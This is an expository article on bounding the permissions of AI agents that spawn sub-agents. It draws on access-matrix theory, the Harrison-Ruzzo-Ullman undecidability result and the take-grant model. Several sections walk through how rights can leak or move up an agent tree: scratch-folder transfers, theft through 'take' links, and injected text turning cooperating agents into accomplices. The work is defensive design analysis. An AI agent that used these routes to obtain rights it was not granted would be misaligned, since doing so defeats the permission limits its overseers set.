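# Can the authority of self-spawning AI agents be bounded in principle?

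## Rights, authority and agents that create agents

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. The action may be reading a file, running a command or starting another agent. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex hand parts of a job to subordinate agents, and some of those can start agents of their own. The person who sets up the first agent may therefore not know how many agents will work on the job or what each will have permission to do.

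Computer scientists faced a closely related problem half a century ago, when many users and programs began to share one machine. The field that grew out of it, access control, studies the rules by which programs obtain and pass on permissions. Its best-known negative result, a 1976 theorem, is about predicting where permissions will spread. The mathematics is the same whether the holder of a permission is a person, a process or a language model, so much of it carries over to agents. How much depends on what "bounded" means and what the bound applies to.

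### The agent and its harness

A language model by itself turns text into text. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) define an agent as a system that selects and executes actions through a harness, the layer of software between the model and its environment. The harness does not include the model's weights or the codebase or website the agent works on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. For questions about permissions, the most useful wording is in *L3M*, where Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe the harness they built at Amazon as the software that turns a model's requests into effects.

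A request has no effect until the harness acts on it, so a developer can limit an agent either in its instructions, which the model may or may not follow, or in the harness's code, where the limit holds whatever the model does. Eisenach and colleagues design for the case in which an attacker controls text that the model reads and the model follows any instructions in it. If a file in the repository states that the agent may push to the main branch, for example, the model may try to push, but the push will fail if the agent's recorded permissions do not include it.

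Gertler and colleagues distinguish two parts of the harness that restrict an agent's actions. The permission model determines which actions run automatically, which need a user's approval and which the harness refuses. The sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Either can fail while the other holds. An agent inside a sound sandbox can delete work it had no permission to delete, and no approval rule can contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Theories about the spread of permissions deal with the permission model and mostly make the large assumption that the sandbox works.

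### What happens at a spawn

Spawning means creating a new agent, the child, at the request of an existing one, the parent. The parent's model makes this request the same way it makes any other. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the parent calls a tool named Agent and passes it a description of the task. A definition file supplies the child's own system prompt (its standing instructions), a list of tools and, optionally, a different model, a permission mode and a directory for memory that lasts between sessions. The harness then starts a new loop for the child.

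A child agent usually starts without its parent's conversation. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent itself passes down only the text of its request and gets back only the child's final message. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. That copy matters for security because it includes any malicious text the parent has read.

An agent can also create child agents without a human requesting each one. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an earlier version of the Codex documentation, limited spawning to explicit user requests. Newer OpenAI documentation describes an Ultra setting in which ChatGPT may hand suitable work to subagents on its own initiative.

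Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) formalize spawning in *When Child Inherits*. They model a system as a set of agents with arrows from parents to children. An agent *a* that holds the right to spawn may add a new agent *b* and an arrow from *a* to *b*. The new agent receives a role, which determines the tools it may use; a set of permitted operations, which may include spawning; a memory mode (all, part or none of the parent's memory); and a lifespan (a single task or indefinite). Each child has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree with the first agent at the root.

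This definition of a spawn requires the parent to hold the right to spawn, but does not require the child's permissions to lie within the parent's. Cai and colleagues add that requirement later, as part of a defence they propose. A rule about who may create agents does not by itself limit the permissions they may give those agents.

A child agent receives a grant, which is the set of rights, limits and conditions under which it will run. Harnesses check grants in different ways. The harness of Eisenach and colleagues compares the child's grant with its parent's when the child is spawned. In OpenAI's Codex, the child inherits the parent's sandbox policy, and settings that the user changed during the session override those in the child's own file. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a child skip permission prompts only if the main conversation already does. But it also lets a definition file connect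 a child to outside servers that the main conversation cannot use, so the file may give the child rights that its parent lacks.

Spawning an agent is one form of delegation, and giving a task to an existing agent is another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating is more than splitting up a task, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. They use "authority" roughly as a manager would. Access control needs a narrower definition, which first requires a way to write down who may do what.

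### The access matrix

The standard notation, the access matrix, comes from Lampson's *Protection* (1971). It is a table with a row for each subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for each object, meaning anything that needs protection. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, where a right is a recorded permission to perform one kind of operation. Subjects also have columns, since they can act on one another.

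Suppose a company sets up an orchestrator, an agent that divides up work. The company lets it read a code repository, write to it and deploy the code, which means putting it into service for customers. The orchestrator spawns a coder, which needs to read and write, and a tester, which needs only to read. The coder and tester may each spawn helpers.

| | Repository | Orchestrator | Coder | Tester |
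|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | read, write, deploy | | message, stop | message, stop |
| Coder | read, write | message | | |
| Tester | read | message | | |

All three agents also hold the right to spawn. The table omits it because the agent it applies to does not exist until another agent uses the right. When the coder spawns a helper, the matrix gains a row and a column, and it can keep growing as long as agents keep spawning.

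An access matrix describes rights at one moment, and Lampson gave a small set of rules for changing it. A subject can copy one of its rights into another subject's row if the right carries a copy flag, and it can choose whether the copy carries the flag too. The owner of an object can add any right over that object to any row. Lampson included the flag because without it, nobody could stop an undebugged subordinate program from giving access away, a reason that would also apply to agents today.

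If the coder's right to write has no copy flag, the coder cannot pass it on. With the flag, the right can pass to a helper, and then to the helper's helpers. If the orchestrator had carelessly made the coder an owner of the repository, the coder could put "deploy" into a helper's row without ever having held that right itself. In access-control theory, a right "leaks" when it is entered into a cell that did not already contain it. The term covers planned grants as well as disastrous ones.

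### Capabilities and the reference monitor

Most cells of a real matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole table. One option is to keep each column with its object, as a list of who may use it. The other is to keep each row with its subject, as a list of things it may use and how. Lampson notes that an entry in this second sort of list usually goes by the name of capability. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a thing and carries the right to use it. (The term has nothing to do with how skilful a model is.)

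Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the benefit of the combination with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program must open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes the program the open connections. In principle the program then needs access to nothing else, though on ordinary Unix it still runs with all of the user's permissions. An orchestrator can similarly give the coder the name of a directory and rely on the coder's general access to the disk, or give it a token that works only for that directory.

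Either way, a component called the reference monitor must check the record before allowing any access. In Lampson's example, a file-management program looks up the relevant cell whenever someone tries to read a file, and refuses if the cell does not contain "read". For agents, the harness is the natural place for this check.

A reference monitor can restrict only the actions it checks, and shell commands are the most common gap in its coverage. Anthropic gives the example of a test-running agent that has tools for reading, searching and running commands but none for editing files. That agent is not read-only, because a command can edit a file. Eisenach and colleagues exclude shells that run outside the sandbox from their confinement argument. For the tester in the table to be read-only, its commands must run where they cannot alter the repository.

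### Right and authority

Suppose the monitor works, the table is accurate, and the coder has no right to deploy. The orchestrator deploys whatever the coder commits once the tester reports that the tests pass. The coder can therefore change what customers receive, even though "deploy" never appears in its row and every agent follows the rules.

The matrix records an agent's rights. The agent's authority is everything it can bring about, by its own rights or through others. Miller and Shapiro, who call a right a "permission", give the example of two programs, Alice and Bob, of which only Alice may read a password file. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it but still has no permission. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from work by Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder, who separated de jure transfers of access from de facto ones. The distinction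 stayed informal for a long time. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions based on a small programming language.

Rights and authority are easy to confuse in current writing about agents. Eisenach and colleagues report that authority narrows as the tree of agents grows, but they are describing the recorded grant, which is a set of rights in the sense used here.

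Authority is harder to establish than rights because it depends on behaviour. The effects the coder can bring about depend on what the orchestrator does with commits. Miller and Shapiro observe that exact prediction is generally impossible, but that a cautious estimate can still give a reliable "no" or "maybe". The most cautious estimate is based only on the arrangement of rights and assumes that every program will do anything it is permitted to do. Knowing how some programs behave allows a tighter estimate.

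They complain that security theorists had stuck to the cautious version for thirty years, treated all programs as hostile, and so concluded that some policies were impossible to enforce when a short, trustworthy program could enforce them. The complaint is fair for short programs, but a language model's behaviour is much harder to vouch for. With agents, there is therefore a good case for trusting the harness's code and treating the models as hostile.

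### Three meanings of "can it be bounded?"

Asking whether this team of agents can be bounded may mean asking whether the harness can enforce a fixed limit, such as "no agent below the orchestrator ever holds the right to deploy". The limit has to hold in every state the system can reach, for any sequence of requests from the models. This is a design problem, because the designer chooses the rules and then has to show that the limit holds at the start and that no permitted step breaks it.

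The question may instead be about prediction, with rules that are already in place and may be bad. Given a starting matrix, can any sequence of permitted steps put "deploy" into a helper's row? Access-control theory calls this the safety question. One can ask it about a single system, or ask whether an algorithm could answer it for every system under any rules. The 1976 theorem is about the general version. Miller and Shapiro remark that people often misread it as proof that the question can't be answered for any system. Even if no algorithm can handle all possible rules, a designer can still choose rules for which the answer is plain.

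The question may also be about authority. Keeping "deploy" in the orchestrator's row did not stop the coder's work from reaching customers, so it is unclear what keeping it there forever would prevent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) raises a similar doubt about information. Two agents each read a dataset that they are entitled to read, a third combines the results, and the combination may reveal something that neither dataset would alone.

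Answers to the safety question use terms from computational complexity. A question is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer in every case. It is undecidable if no such algorithm exists, however fast the computer, though many individual cases may still be easy. The classic undecidable question is whether a given program will ever halt.

A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a short list of spawns and grants that leads to a leak can be checked by replaying it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. They are at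 least as hard as the NP-complete problems and probably harder. A safety question can be PSPACE-complete when each state of the matrix fits easily in memory but the shortest sequence of steps to a leak may be too long to write down.

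## Why no general algorithm can decide whether a right will leak

Lampson's copy flags and owners are one set of rules for changing an access matrix, and a harness designer could write many others. Studying them all at once requires a common notation. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) introduces one and proves that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system the notation can describe.

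### Writing the rules as commands

Their model consists of a finite list of rights, a finite list of commands and an access matrix. They call the rights generic because a right such as "read" or "own" applies to a particular subject and object only once it appears in a cell of the matrix. Running a command can change the matrix, but not the list of rights or the list of commands.

A command has parameters, which stand for subjects and objects, and it may have a condition, which lists rights that certain cells must contain. If all those rights are present, the body of the command runs from top to bottom; otherwise nothing happens. The body is a sequence built from six primitive operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. A new subject starts with an empty row and an empty column.

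In this notation, the orchestrator could spawn the tester with the command below. The right to spawn must be stored in a cell, so each agent that has it holds it over itself.

```
command SPAWN_READER(parent, child, repo)
  if   spawn in (parent, parent) and
       read in (parent, repo)
  then create subject child
       enter read into (child, repo)
       enter spawn into (child, child)
       enter message into (parent, child)
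       enter stop into (parent, child)
       enter message into (child, parent)
end
```

A similar command, SPAWN_WRITER, would also check that the parent holds "write" and then enter "write" into the child's row. The orchestrator could use it to spawn the coder. Since each child receives the right to spawn, the number of agents has no limit.

The designer chooses whether to include the test for the parent's "read". The notation would also allow the command without that line, because it is meant to describe rules, including bad ones.

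Harrison and colleagues kept commands simple so that the model would exclude general-purpose computation. A command has no loops or branches, and a condition can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent. This leaves out some ordinary rules. For example, no single command can stop an agent and all its descendants, because the number of descendants varies. Li and Tripunitara point out a similar gap in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*. In some systems, removing a user transfers all the objects that user owned to someone else in one step, but a command without loops cannot go through them all.

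### What counts as a leak

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell of the matrix that lacked it immediately before. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it, and safe otherwise. The commands can come in any order and take any parameters, so the definition covers whatever the models might request.

A right still leaks if the command that enters it also deletes it before finishing. Harrison and colleagues use this to represent indirect access. Suppose the tester may not read a customer database but may have the orchestrator read it for the tester. The designer can write a command that enters "read" into the tester's cell and immediately deletes it. The matrix ends unchanged, but the safety test detects the brief entry, which marks the moment at which the data would pass. The matrix can represent some of an agent's authority this way,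 provided the designer anticipated the route.

The test gives useless answers if applied carelessly. Suppose a command lets any agent that holds "deploy" pass it to any agent it may message. The orchestrator could then pass it to the coder, so the matrix is unsafe for "deploy" even if the company trusts the orchestrator never to do this. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the test, to find out what the others could do without their help. Once the orchestrator's row and column are deleted, nobody holds "deploy", so the matrix is safe for that right.

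Li and Tripunitara call it incorrect to delete trusted subjects from the matrix, because the other subjects may be able to use a trusted subject as an intermediary. For example, if a command lets an agent copy "deploy" from any agent it may message, the coder can take the right from the orchestrator without the orchestrator doing anything. Deleting the orchestrator from the matrix hides this leak. Li and Tripunitara keep trusted subjects in the matrix and exclude only the steps that those subjects initiate. Their method needs rules that record who initiates each step, and the 1976 commands do not record this.

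### A Turing machine made of subjects

The proof builds on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a designated final state. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of cells with a left end but no right end, a head that stands at one cell, and a finite number of internal states. Each cell holds one symbol, at first a blank. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a finite table determines which symbol to write, which state comes next and whether the head moves one cell left or right. Such a machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

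Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into a protection system that imitates it. Each tape cell that the head has visited becomes a subject. Each subject holds "own" over its right-hand neighbour, which puts the subjects in order. The machine's symbols and states become rights. If the third cell contains Y, the third subject holds the right Y over itself. The subject at the head's position also holds the machine's current state over itself, and the last subject holds a marker named "end". A tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the machine in state *q* and the head at the second cell, looks like this:

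| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, *q* | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that in state *q*, at symbol X, the machine writes Y, changes to state *p* and moves left. The matching command takes two subjects and requires that the first own the second and that the second hold *q* and X over itself. Only s1 and s2 meet this condition. The command deletes *q* and X from s2's rights over itself, adds Y to them, and adds *p* to s1's rights over itself. The matrix now represents the tape after the move. Moves to the right work the same way as long as the head stays among subjects that already exist.

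If the head stands at the last subject and has to move right, the next subject does not exist yet, so another command creates it. For a machine that writes Y, changes to *p* and moves right, the command is:

```
command EXTEND(last, new)
  if   end in (last, last) and
       q in (last, last) and
       X in (last, last)
  then delete q from (last, last)
       delete X from (last, last)
       delete end from (last, last)
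       create subject new
       enter Y into (last, last)
       enter own into (last, new)
       enter blank into (new, new)
       enter p into (new, new)
       enter end into (new, new)
end
```

Each command deletes one state and enters one, so the matrix always contains exactly one state. The machine never has more than one possible move, so at most one command can run at any time, and the protection system simulates the machine's computation step by step. The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

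Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a small gap. If the machine starts in its final state, the corresponding right is in the matrix from the start, so it never leaks. Checking for that case first fixes the gap.

The subjects in this proof never have more than one possible action, so they make no decisions. The difficulty comes entirely from the rules and the supply of new subjects. Replacing language models with simple, predictable programs would therefore not make the general question easier.

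Creation makes the memory unbounded. Without it, the tape could never be longer than the number of subjects at the start, and the matrix could take only finitely many forms. For instance, with five rights, three subjects and ten objects, there are 150 places where a right is either present or absent, so there are 2^150, or about 10^45, ways to fill the matrix. An algorithm could in principle check them all. When commands can add rows and columns without limit, there are infinitely many possible matrices, and each new subject can store information that later steps depend on.

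### One set of rules with no algorithm

Harrison and colleagues also showed that for some sets of rules, even a specially written algorithm cannot decide safety in every case, so a vendor may not be able to ship a harness with its own fully reliable checker. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Converting the universal machine into a protection system gives one fixed list of rights and commands, and only the starting matrix varies. No algorithm can correctly decide whether each starting matrix is safe.

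Proving that a right can leak is easier than proving that it can't. If a leak exists, a program that tries every sequence of commands, shortest first, will eventually find it. If none exists, the program may run forever. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes DEPSEARCH, a heuristic algorithm that looks for a sequence of inputs leading to a leak. Such a tool can prove that a configuration is unsafe, but if it finds nothing, it has ruled out leaks only in the sequences it covered.

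### Simpler commands

Harrison and colleagues left open which features make safety undecidable. The table lists the main results for restricted commands and whether SPAWN_READER would satisfy each restriction.

| Restriction on commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? | Does SPAWN_READER qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| One operation each | Yes | No, it has six |
| No creation | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete | No |
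| No deletion or destruction, one test each | Yes | No, it makes two tests |
| No deletion or destruction, up to two tests each | No | Yes |

Harrison and colleagues found that when each command performs only one operation, the shortest route to a leak has a limited length. They reasoned that conditions cannot test for absence, so deletions never help and can be removed from the route. A command that creates a subject cannot also enter a right, so nothing distinguishes the new subject, and any later step that involves it would work equally well with an existing one. A route therefore needs to create a subject only if there was none at the start, and then only once. The remaining steps each enter a right into a cell that lacked it.

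If *g* is the number of rights, and |S0| and |O0| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start, the number of steps leading up to the leaking command is at most

*g*(|S0| + 1)(|O0| + 1) + 1.

With 5 rights, 3 subjects and 10 objects (including the subjects), this comes to 5 × 4 × 11 + 1 = 221. An algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. For any fixed set of commands, a much faster method runs in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

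Deciding whether a right can leak is NP-complete if the algorithm must handle any set of one-operation commands. Harrison and colleagues needed only a single command to show this. They started from a standard NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a network of people contains *k* people who all know each other. The matrix records who knows whom, and a command with *k* parameters tests every pair before entering a right. The right can leak exactly when such a group exists, so even one command can be hard to analyse if its condition is long enough.

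Tripunitara and Li showed that the argument for ignoring deletions fails under the 1976 definition of a leak. Their counterexample has one subject, which holds a right over itself, and two commands, one that deletes the right from that cell and one that enters it. Running the first command and then the second is a leak, because the cell did not contain the right immediately before the second command. Without the deletion, nothing leaks. Tripunitara and Li derived new limits for five cases, depending on what the shortest route creates. For the numbers above, the largest limit is 334 steps, compared with 221 from the original formula. The problem is still NP-complete despite the faulty proof, which several textbooks had reproduced.

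Few people would worry about a subject that regains a right it had at the start. Tripunitara and Li therefore prefer another definition, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it in the starting matrix and still be there when the command ends. The original argument about deletions is correct under this definition. The undecidability proof works under both definitions because it never relies on deleting the final-state right and entering it again.

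Tripunitara and Li also examined whether a particular helper can ever hold "deploy" over a particular repository, which is closer to what a company would ask. Harrison and colleagues had tried to convert questions about one particular object into the general question. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the conversion and noted that even a correct one would not show that the narrower questions are undecidable, since easy problems can also be converted into undecidable ones. They instead converted the general question, which is undecidable, into the narrower ones, which shows that naming the helper and the repository does not make safety decidable. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), a complexity study of a newer access-control model, cites their treatment as its direct inspiration.

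One-operation commands are of little use for spawning, because a spawn has to create an agent and give it rights in the same step. Even creating a file in Harrison and colleagues' Unix example takes two operations, creating the file and recording its owner. They admitted that systems limited to one-operation commands were not very realistic.

Systems without creation are more realistic, but deciding whether they are safe can still take an impractical amount of time. The proof uses the same encoding as before, with the whole tape laid out in the starting matrix. Harrison and colleagues observe that every real computer limits the number of objects, which makes safety decidable but not necessarily easy to decide. A cap on the number of agents would do the same.

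In *Monotonic Protection Systems* (1978), Harrison and Ruzzo studied systems without deletion or destruction, where rights only accumulate. They proved that whether a right will leak is still undecidable, even if no command makes more than two tests. The 1976 proof relied on erasing symbols, but a system that can create subjects can instead write each new version of the tape onto fresh subjects and leave the old versions alone.

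Safety becomes decidable if each command is limited to one test, but a command can then no longer act on a combination of facts recorded in different cells, which spawning usually requires. For example, SPAWN_READER tests both that the parent may spawn and that it may read the repository, and dropping either test would make the rule worse. Later researchers had more success by restricting which types of subject may create which others.

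### Proving one system safe

SPAWN_READER is easy to analyse, even though no general algorithm can decide whether a right will leak for the class of commands it belongs to. Suppose it and SPAWN_WRITER are the only commands in the system. Neither enters "deploy" anywhere, so that right can never leak. "Write" can spread, but only to a new agent whose parent already holds it. The tester does not hold it, so none of the tester's descendants can receive it. This argument covers all the infinitely many matrices the system can reach.

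Harrison and colleagues listed the implications of their theorem because they expected readers to misunderstand it. They compared safety with ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell, for every context-free grammar, whether it allows two readings of the same text. Language designers nevertheless prove particular grammars unambiguous. They also have a test that guarantees this for a large and useful class, although a grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues had looked for a comparable class of protection systems but had not found one. They still wrote that the theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would merely have to work on restricted or individual cases. *Proving Protection Systems Safe* (Denning, Denning and colleagues, 1976) appeared three months later, with Harrison and Ruzzo as co-authors.

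Some later researchers read too much into the theorem, concluding that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who may use their things. Li and Tripunitara call this a myth and set out to dispel it. Their main example is Graham and Denning's 1972 scheme, which builds on Lampson's copy flags and owners. The scheme allows unlimited creation of subjects and objects, but Li and Tripunitara's algorithm decides its safety in time at most cubic in the size of the input.

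The algorithm checks only the starting matrix. Suppose the repository exists and we want to know whether the coder could get "deploy" over it. The answer is yes if the coder already has the right, or if any untrusted agent owns the repository or holds "deploy" with the copy flag. It is also yes if an untrusted agent owns the repository's owner, or is further up the chain of owners, because an agent that destroys a subject it owns inherits that subject's possessions. Otherwise the answer is no. New agents don't complicate the analysis because they have no rights over the repository until an existing agent grants them.

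### Does the theorem apply to agent delegation?

Agents that create agents and hand them permissions form a protection system. Safety is undecidable for protection systems in general, but that does not rule out securing agent delegation, because whoever builds a harness also writes its rules.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) takes this approach with an agent that prepares data for organisations to share. The agent drafts an access policy and a human reviews it. The publishing interface accepts only an approval that the agent cannot issue or obtain for itself. Nothing the agent does can change who may access what, so the safety question is decidable, and the agent never gains a right. The proof also had to cover negotiation with other parties, which would otherwise have given the agent another way to change the permissions. The design does not prevent the agent from influencing what the human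 approves.

A spawning agent always changes the matrix, because every spawn adds a row, but it can still work under rules like SPAWN_WRITER. Eisenach and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for their harness, showing that a descendant's grant lies within the first agent's grant, extended only by its ancestors' own references and mail. Their system is a counterexample to the claim that delegation cannot be secured, at least for recorded rights.

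Another version of the argument starts from agents' behaviour. *SoK* (2025), a paper on authorization for language-model agents, equates predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action with the halting problem, and infers that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Both claims are about how agents use rights they already have. In an example from *SoK*, an agent with permission to read email may summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links. The access matrix is the same in both cases. Even an unpredictable agent cannot add "deploy" to its own row of the matrix if no command allows it.

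The theorem does apply to harnesses that let customers write their own rules in a language that can express everything these commands can. No checker will classify every configuration of such a harness correctly. A checker that always gives an answer and never approves an unsafe configuration must reject some safe ones. The vendor can accept those rejections or offer a more limited language. Either way, agents must not be able to edit the rules, for instance by changing the files that define the next agents' grants, because a proof about the original rules would not cover the edited ones.

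## The take-grant model, where leakage can be decided quickly

Harrison and colleagues let the designer write any commands, and no algorithm can decide safety for every system that results. Two months later, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, 1976) fixed one small set of rules, now called the take-grant model, and worked out how far rights can spread under them. With these rules, an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the size of the starting state.

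### Four rules on a graph

The model redraws the access matrix as a graph. Every subject and object is a point, and an arrow from *x* to *y* lists the rights that *x* holds over *y*. Only subjects can act, but objects may hold rights too, as a folder might hold access tokens. Most rights, such as "read" and "deploy", play no part in changing the graph. The exceptions are "take" and "grant". (Here "grant" is the name of a single right, not the bundle of permissions that a new agent starts with.)

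Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists four rules, each of which a subject *x* can apply:

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take | *x* holds "take" over *y*, and *y* holds a right over *z* | *x* gets that right over *z* |
| Grant | *x* holds "grant" over *y*, and *x* holds a right over *z* | *y* gets that right over *z* |
| Create | None | A new subject or object appears, and *x* gets any rights it chooses over it |
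| Remove | *x* holds rights over *y* | *x* gives up some or all of them |

In the notation of Harrison and colleagues, the take rule needs two tests and the create rule needs at least two operations. Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, points out that this puts the take-grant model outside the classes of commands that Harrison and colleagues had shown to be decidable. The test for leakage must therefore be fast because of what these particular rules do. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, attributes its speed to each rule performing a single operation, but that can't be right, because the create rule creates a point and labels an arrow to it, which are separate operations.

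### Sending a right back up the tree

Suppose the coder's definition file lets it read a password vault. The company denies the orchestrator access to the vault because the orchestrator reads email from strangers. The orchestrator holds "grant" over the coder so that it can give the coder rights as the work requires. The coder holds neither "take" nor "grant" over anything, and nobody holds "take" over the coder. Rights therefore seem to pass only from the orchestrator to the coder.

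Snyder gives a four-step sequence that moves a right the other way. With the agents' names filled in, it runs as follows:

| Step | New right |
|---|---|
| 1. The orchestrator creates a folder | Orchestrator: "take" and "grant" over the folder |
| 2. The orchestrator grants to the coder | Coder: "grant" over the folder |
| 3. The coder grants to the folder | Folder: "read" over the vault |
| 4. The orchestrator takes from the folder | Orchestrator: "read" over the vault |

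The folder does nothing, so it need not be an agent, but it does have to be new. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) uses the same example to show that the right could not move without the create rule.

The trick also works with "take". Suppose the orchestrator supervises the coder and holds "take" over it, so it can collect any right the coder has. The coder creates a folder. The orchestrator takes "grant" over the folder from the coder and uses it to put its own "deploy" right in the folder, and the coder then takes that right out. The coder now holds "deploy", even though the link was meant for supervising it.

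In both sequences, each party passes on only rights it holds, which is the rule agent designs usually rely on. Tomašev and colleagues, for instance, require an agent that sub-delegates to pass on only the resources that the subtask needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic schemes that stop further delegation from expanding a set of permissions. Such rules limit what each transfer can include but not its direction. To keep rights from moving upward, a harness must also control who may receive them, or end all transfers once a child has started.

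If every child began with a subset of its parent's rights and never gained any others, it would be harmless for children to pass rights up to their parents, because a parent would already have any right it received. This becomes a problem when a child gets a right from somewhere else, such as a definition file, a human's approval halfway through the job or an agent on another team. Once the parent has that right, it can also pass it to the child's siblings.

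### Who can obtain what

Both kinds of link work in both directions when the agents at each end cooperate, so the general result does not depend on the direction of arrows between subjects. An island is a group of subjects, as large as possible, connected by "take" or "grant" arrows in either direction. Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member holds. If the orchestrator holds "grant" over both the coder and the tester, all three are on one island, and the tester can end up reading the vault.

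Objects make this more complicated because they cannot act, so direction matters when a path runs through them. Three kinds of path are useful:

- A terminal span is a chain of "take" arrows leading away from a subject. The subject can fetch rights from the far end.
- An initial span is a chain of "take" arrows (possibly none) followed by one "grant" arrow. The subject can deliver rights to the far end.
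- A bridge connects two subjects through objects. It is either a chain of "take" arrows that all point the same way, or a "grant" arrow, pointing either way, that each subject can reach by a chain of zero or more "take" arrows.

A folder that one agent can put rights into and another can take rights from is a bridge, and rights can cross it in both directions. Bishop shows how the agent on the taking side can send rights back, again using a newly created point. Two agents have no bridge through a folder if both can only take rights from it or both can only put rights into it.

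A point *x* that lacks some right over *y* can obtain it exactly when all of the following are true of the starting graph:

1. Some point *s* holds the right over *y*.
2. Some subject *s′* either is *s* or has a terminal span to *s*.
3. Some subject *x′* either is *x* or has an initial span to *x*.
4. A chain of islands, each with a bridge to the next, leads from the island of *x′* to the island of *s′*.

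Jones and colleagues proved this for graphs with objects. In 1977, Lipton and Snyder treated the case where every point is a subject. In that case, it is enough that a path of "take" and "grant" arrows connects *x* to a holder of the right.

A program can check the conditions by searching outward along the arrows while keeping track of which part of a span or bridge it is on. The search takes time proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows. For 1,000 agents and files with 10,000 arrows between them, the program examines about 11,000 items a few times each.

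The conditions depend only on the starting graph, even though agents may keep creating other agents forever. Bishop's proof shows why the starting graph is enough. No rule can produce a right over an existing thing unless somebody already holds that right over it. Removing rights never helps a leak, and every creation step can be moved to the start of the sequence without changing the outcome. Each new agent is then connected to the original graph only through the original agent it descends from, so any existing right that reaches the new agent could have reached that ancestor instead. A thousand extra helpers therefore give the orchestrator no access that it could not have obtained with one or two scratch folders.

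For a tree of agents, the theorem limits the rights the tree can gain from outside but hardly restricts how rights spread within it. Suppose the first agent has no "take" or "grant" arrows to or from anything outside, and the harness never adds rights of its own. No descendant can then obtain a right over an existing file or service unless the first agent had that right. But as long as parents keep "take" or "grant" over their children, any agent in the tree can obtain any right that another agent in it holds.

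### Theft and the number of accomplices

All of this assumes perfect cooperation. Snyder also asked what happens when the agents that initially hold a right refuse to pass it on. A theft here is a transfer in which none of these agents grants the right to anyone. They may still help in other ways, for example if someone tricks them into granting a different right.

An agent can steal a right that it lacks exactly when it can obtain "take" over one of the holders. In the vault example, nobody holds "take" over the coder and none of the rules can produce it, so the orchestrator can get the right to the password vault only if the coder puts that right into the folder. If the orchestrator had held "take" over the coder, it could have taken the right in one step. A parent that only needs to hand down rights should therefore not hold "take" over its children.

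Nobody can guarantee that a language model holding a right will refuse to pass it on. Unless the harness enforces that refusal, the test that assumes full cooperation is safer.

Snyder also worked out the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move. The method uses a "conspiracy graph" of the subjects. Each subject has a set containing itself and every point that it can fetch from or deliver to along a span. Two subjects are connected if their sets overlap, ignoring any point that both can only fetch from or both can only deliver to. The minimum is the number of subjects on the shortest path from a subject that can deliver to the recipient to one that can fetch the right from its holder. The path can start at the recipient if the recipient is a subject, and end at the holder if the holder is one.

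Leaking the vault right takes two conspirators, the orchestrator and the coder. The same two are enough for it to reach the tester, which receives the right from the orchestrator without doing anything. Longer chains need more conspirators. If the first agent holds "grant" over a second, the second over a third, and so on down to a tenth, a right held only by the tenth reaches the first only if all ten act.

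Bishop and Snyder suggest using the number of accomplices needed as a rough guide to how likely a transfer is, because a larger group is harder to recruit. That makes sense for people with different interests, but it would be a poor guide for ten agents that run the same model and read the same repository, since one malicious file might turn them all into accomplices.

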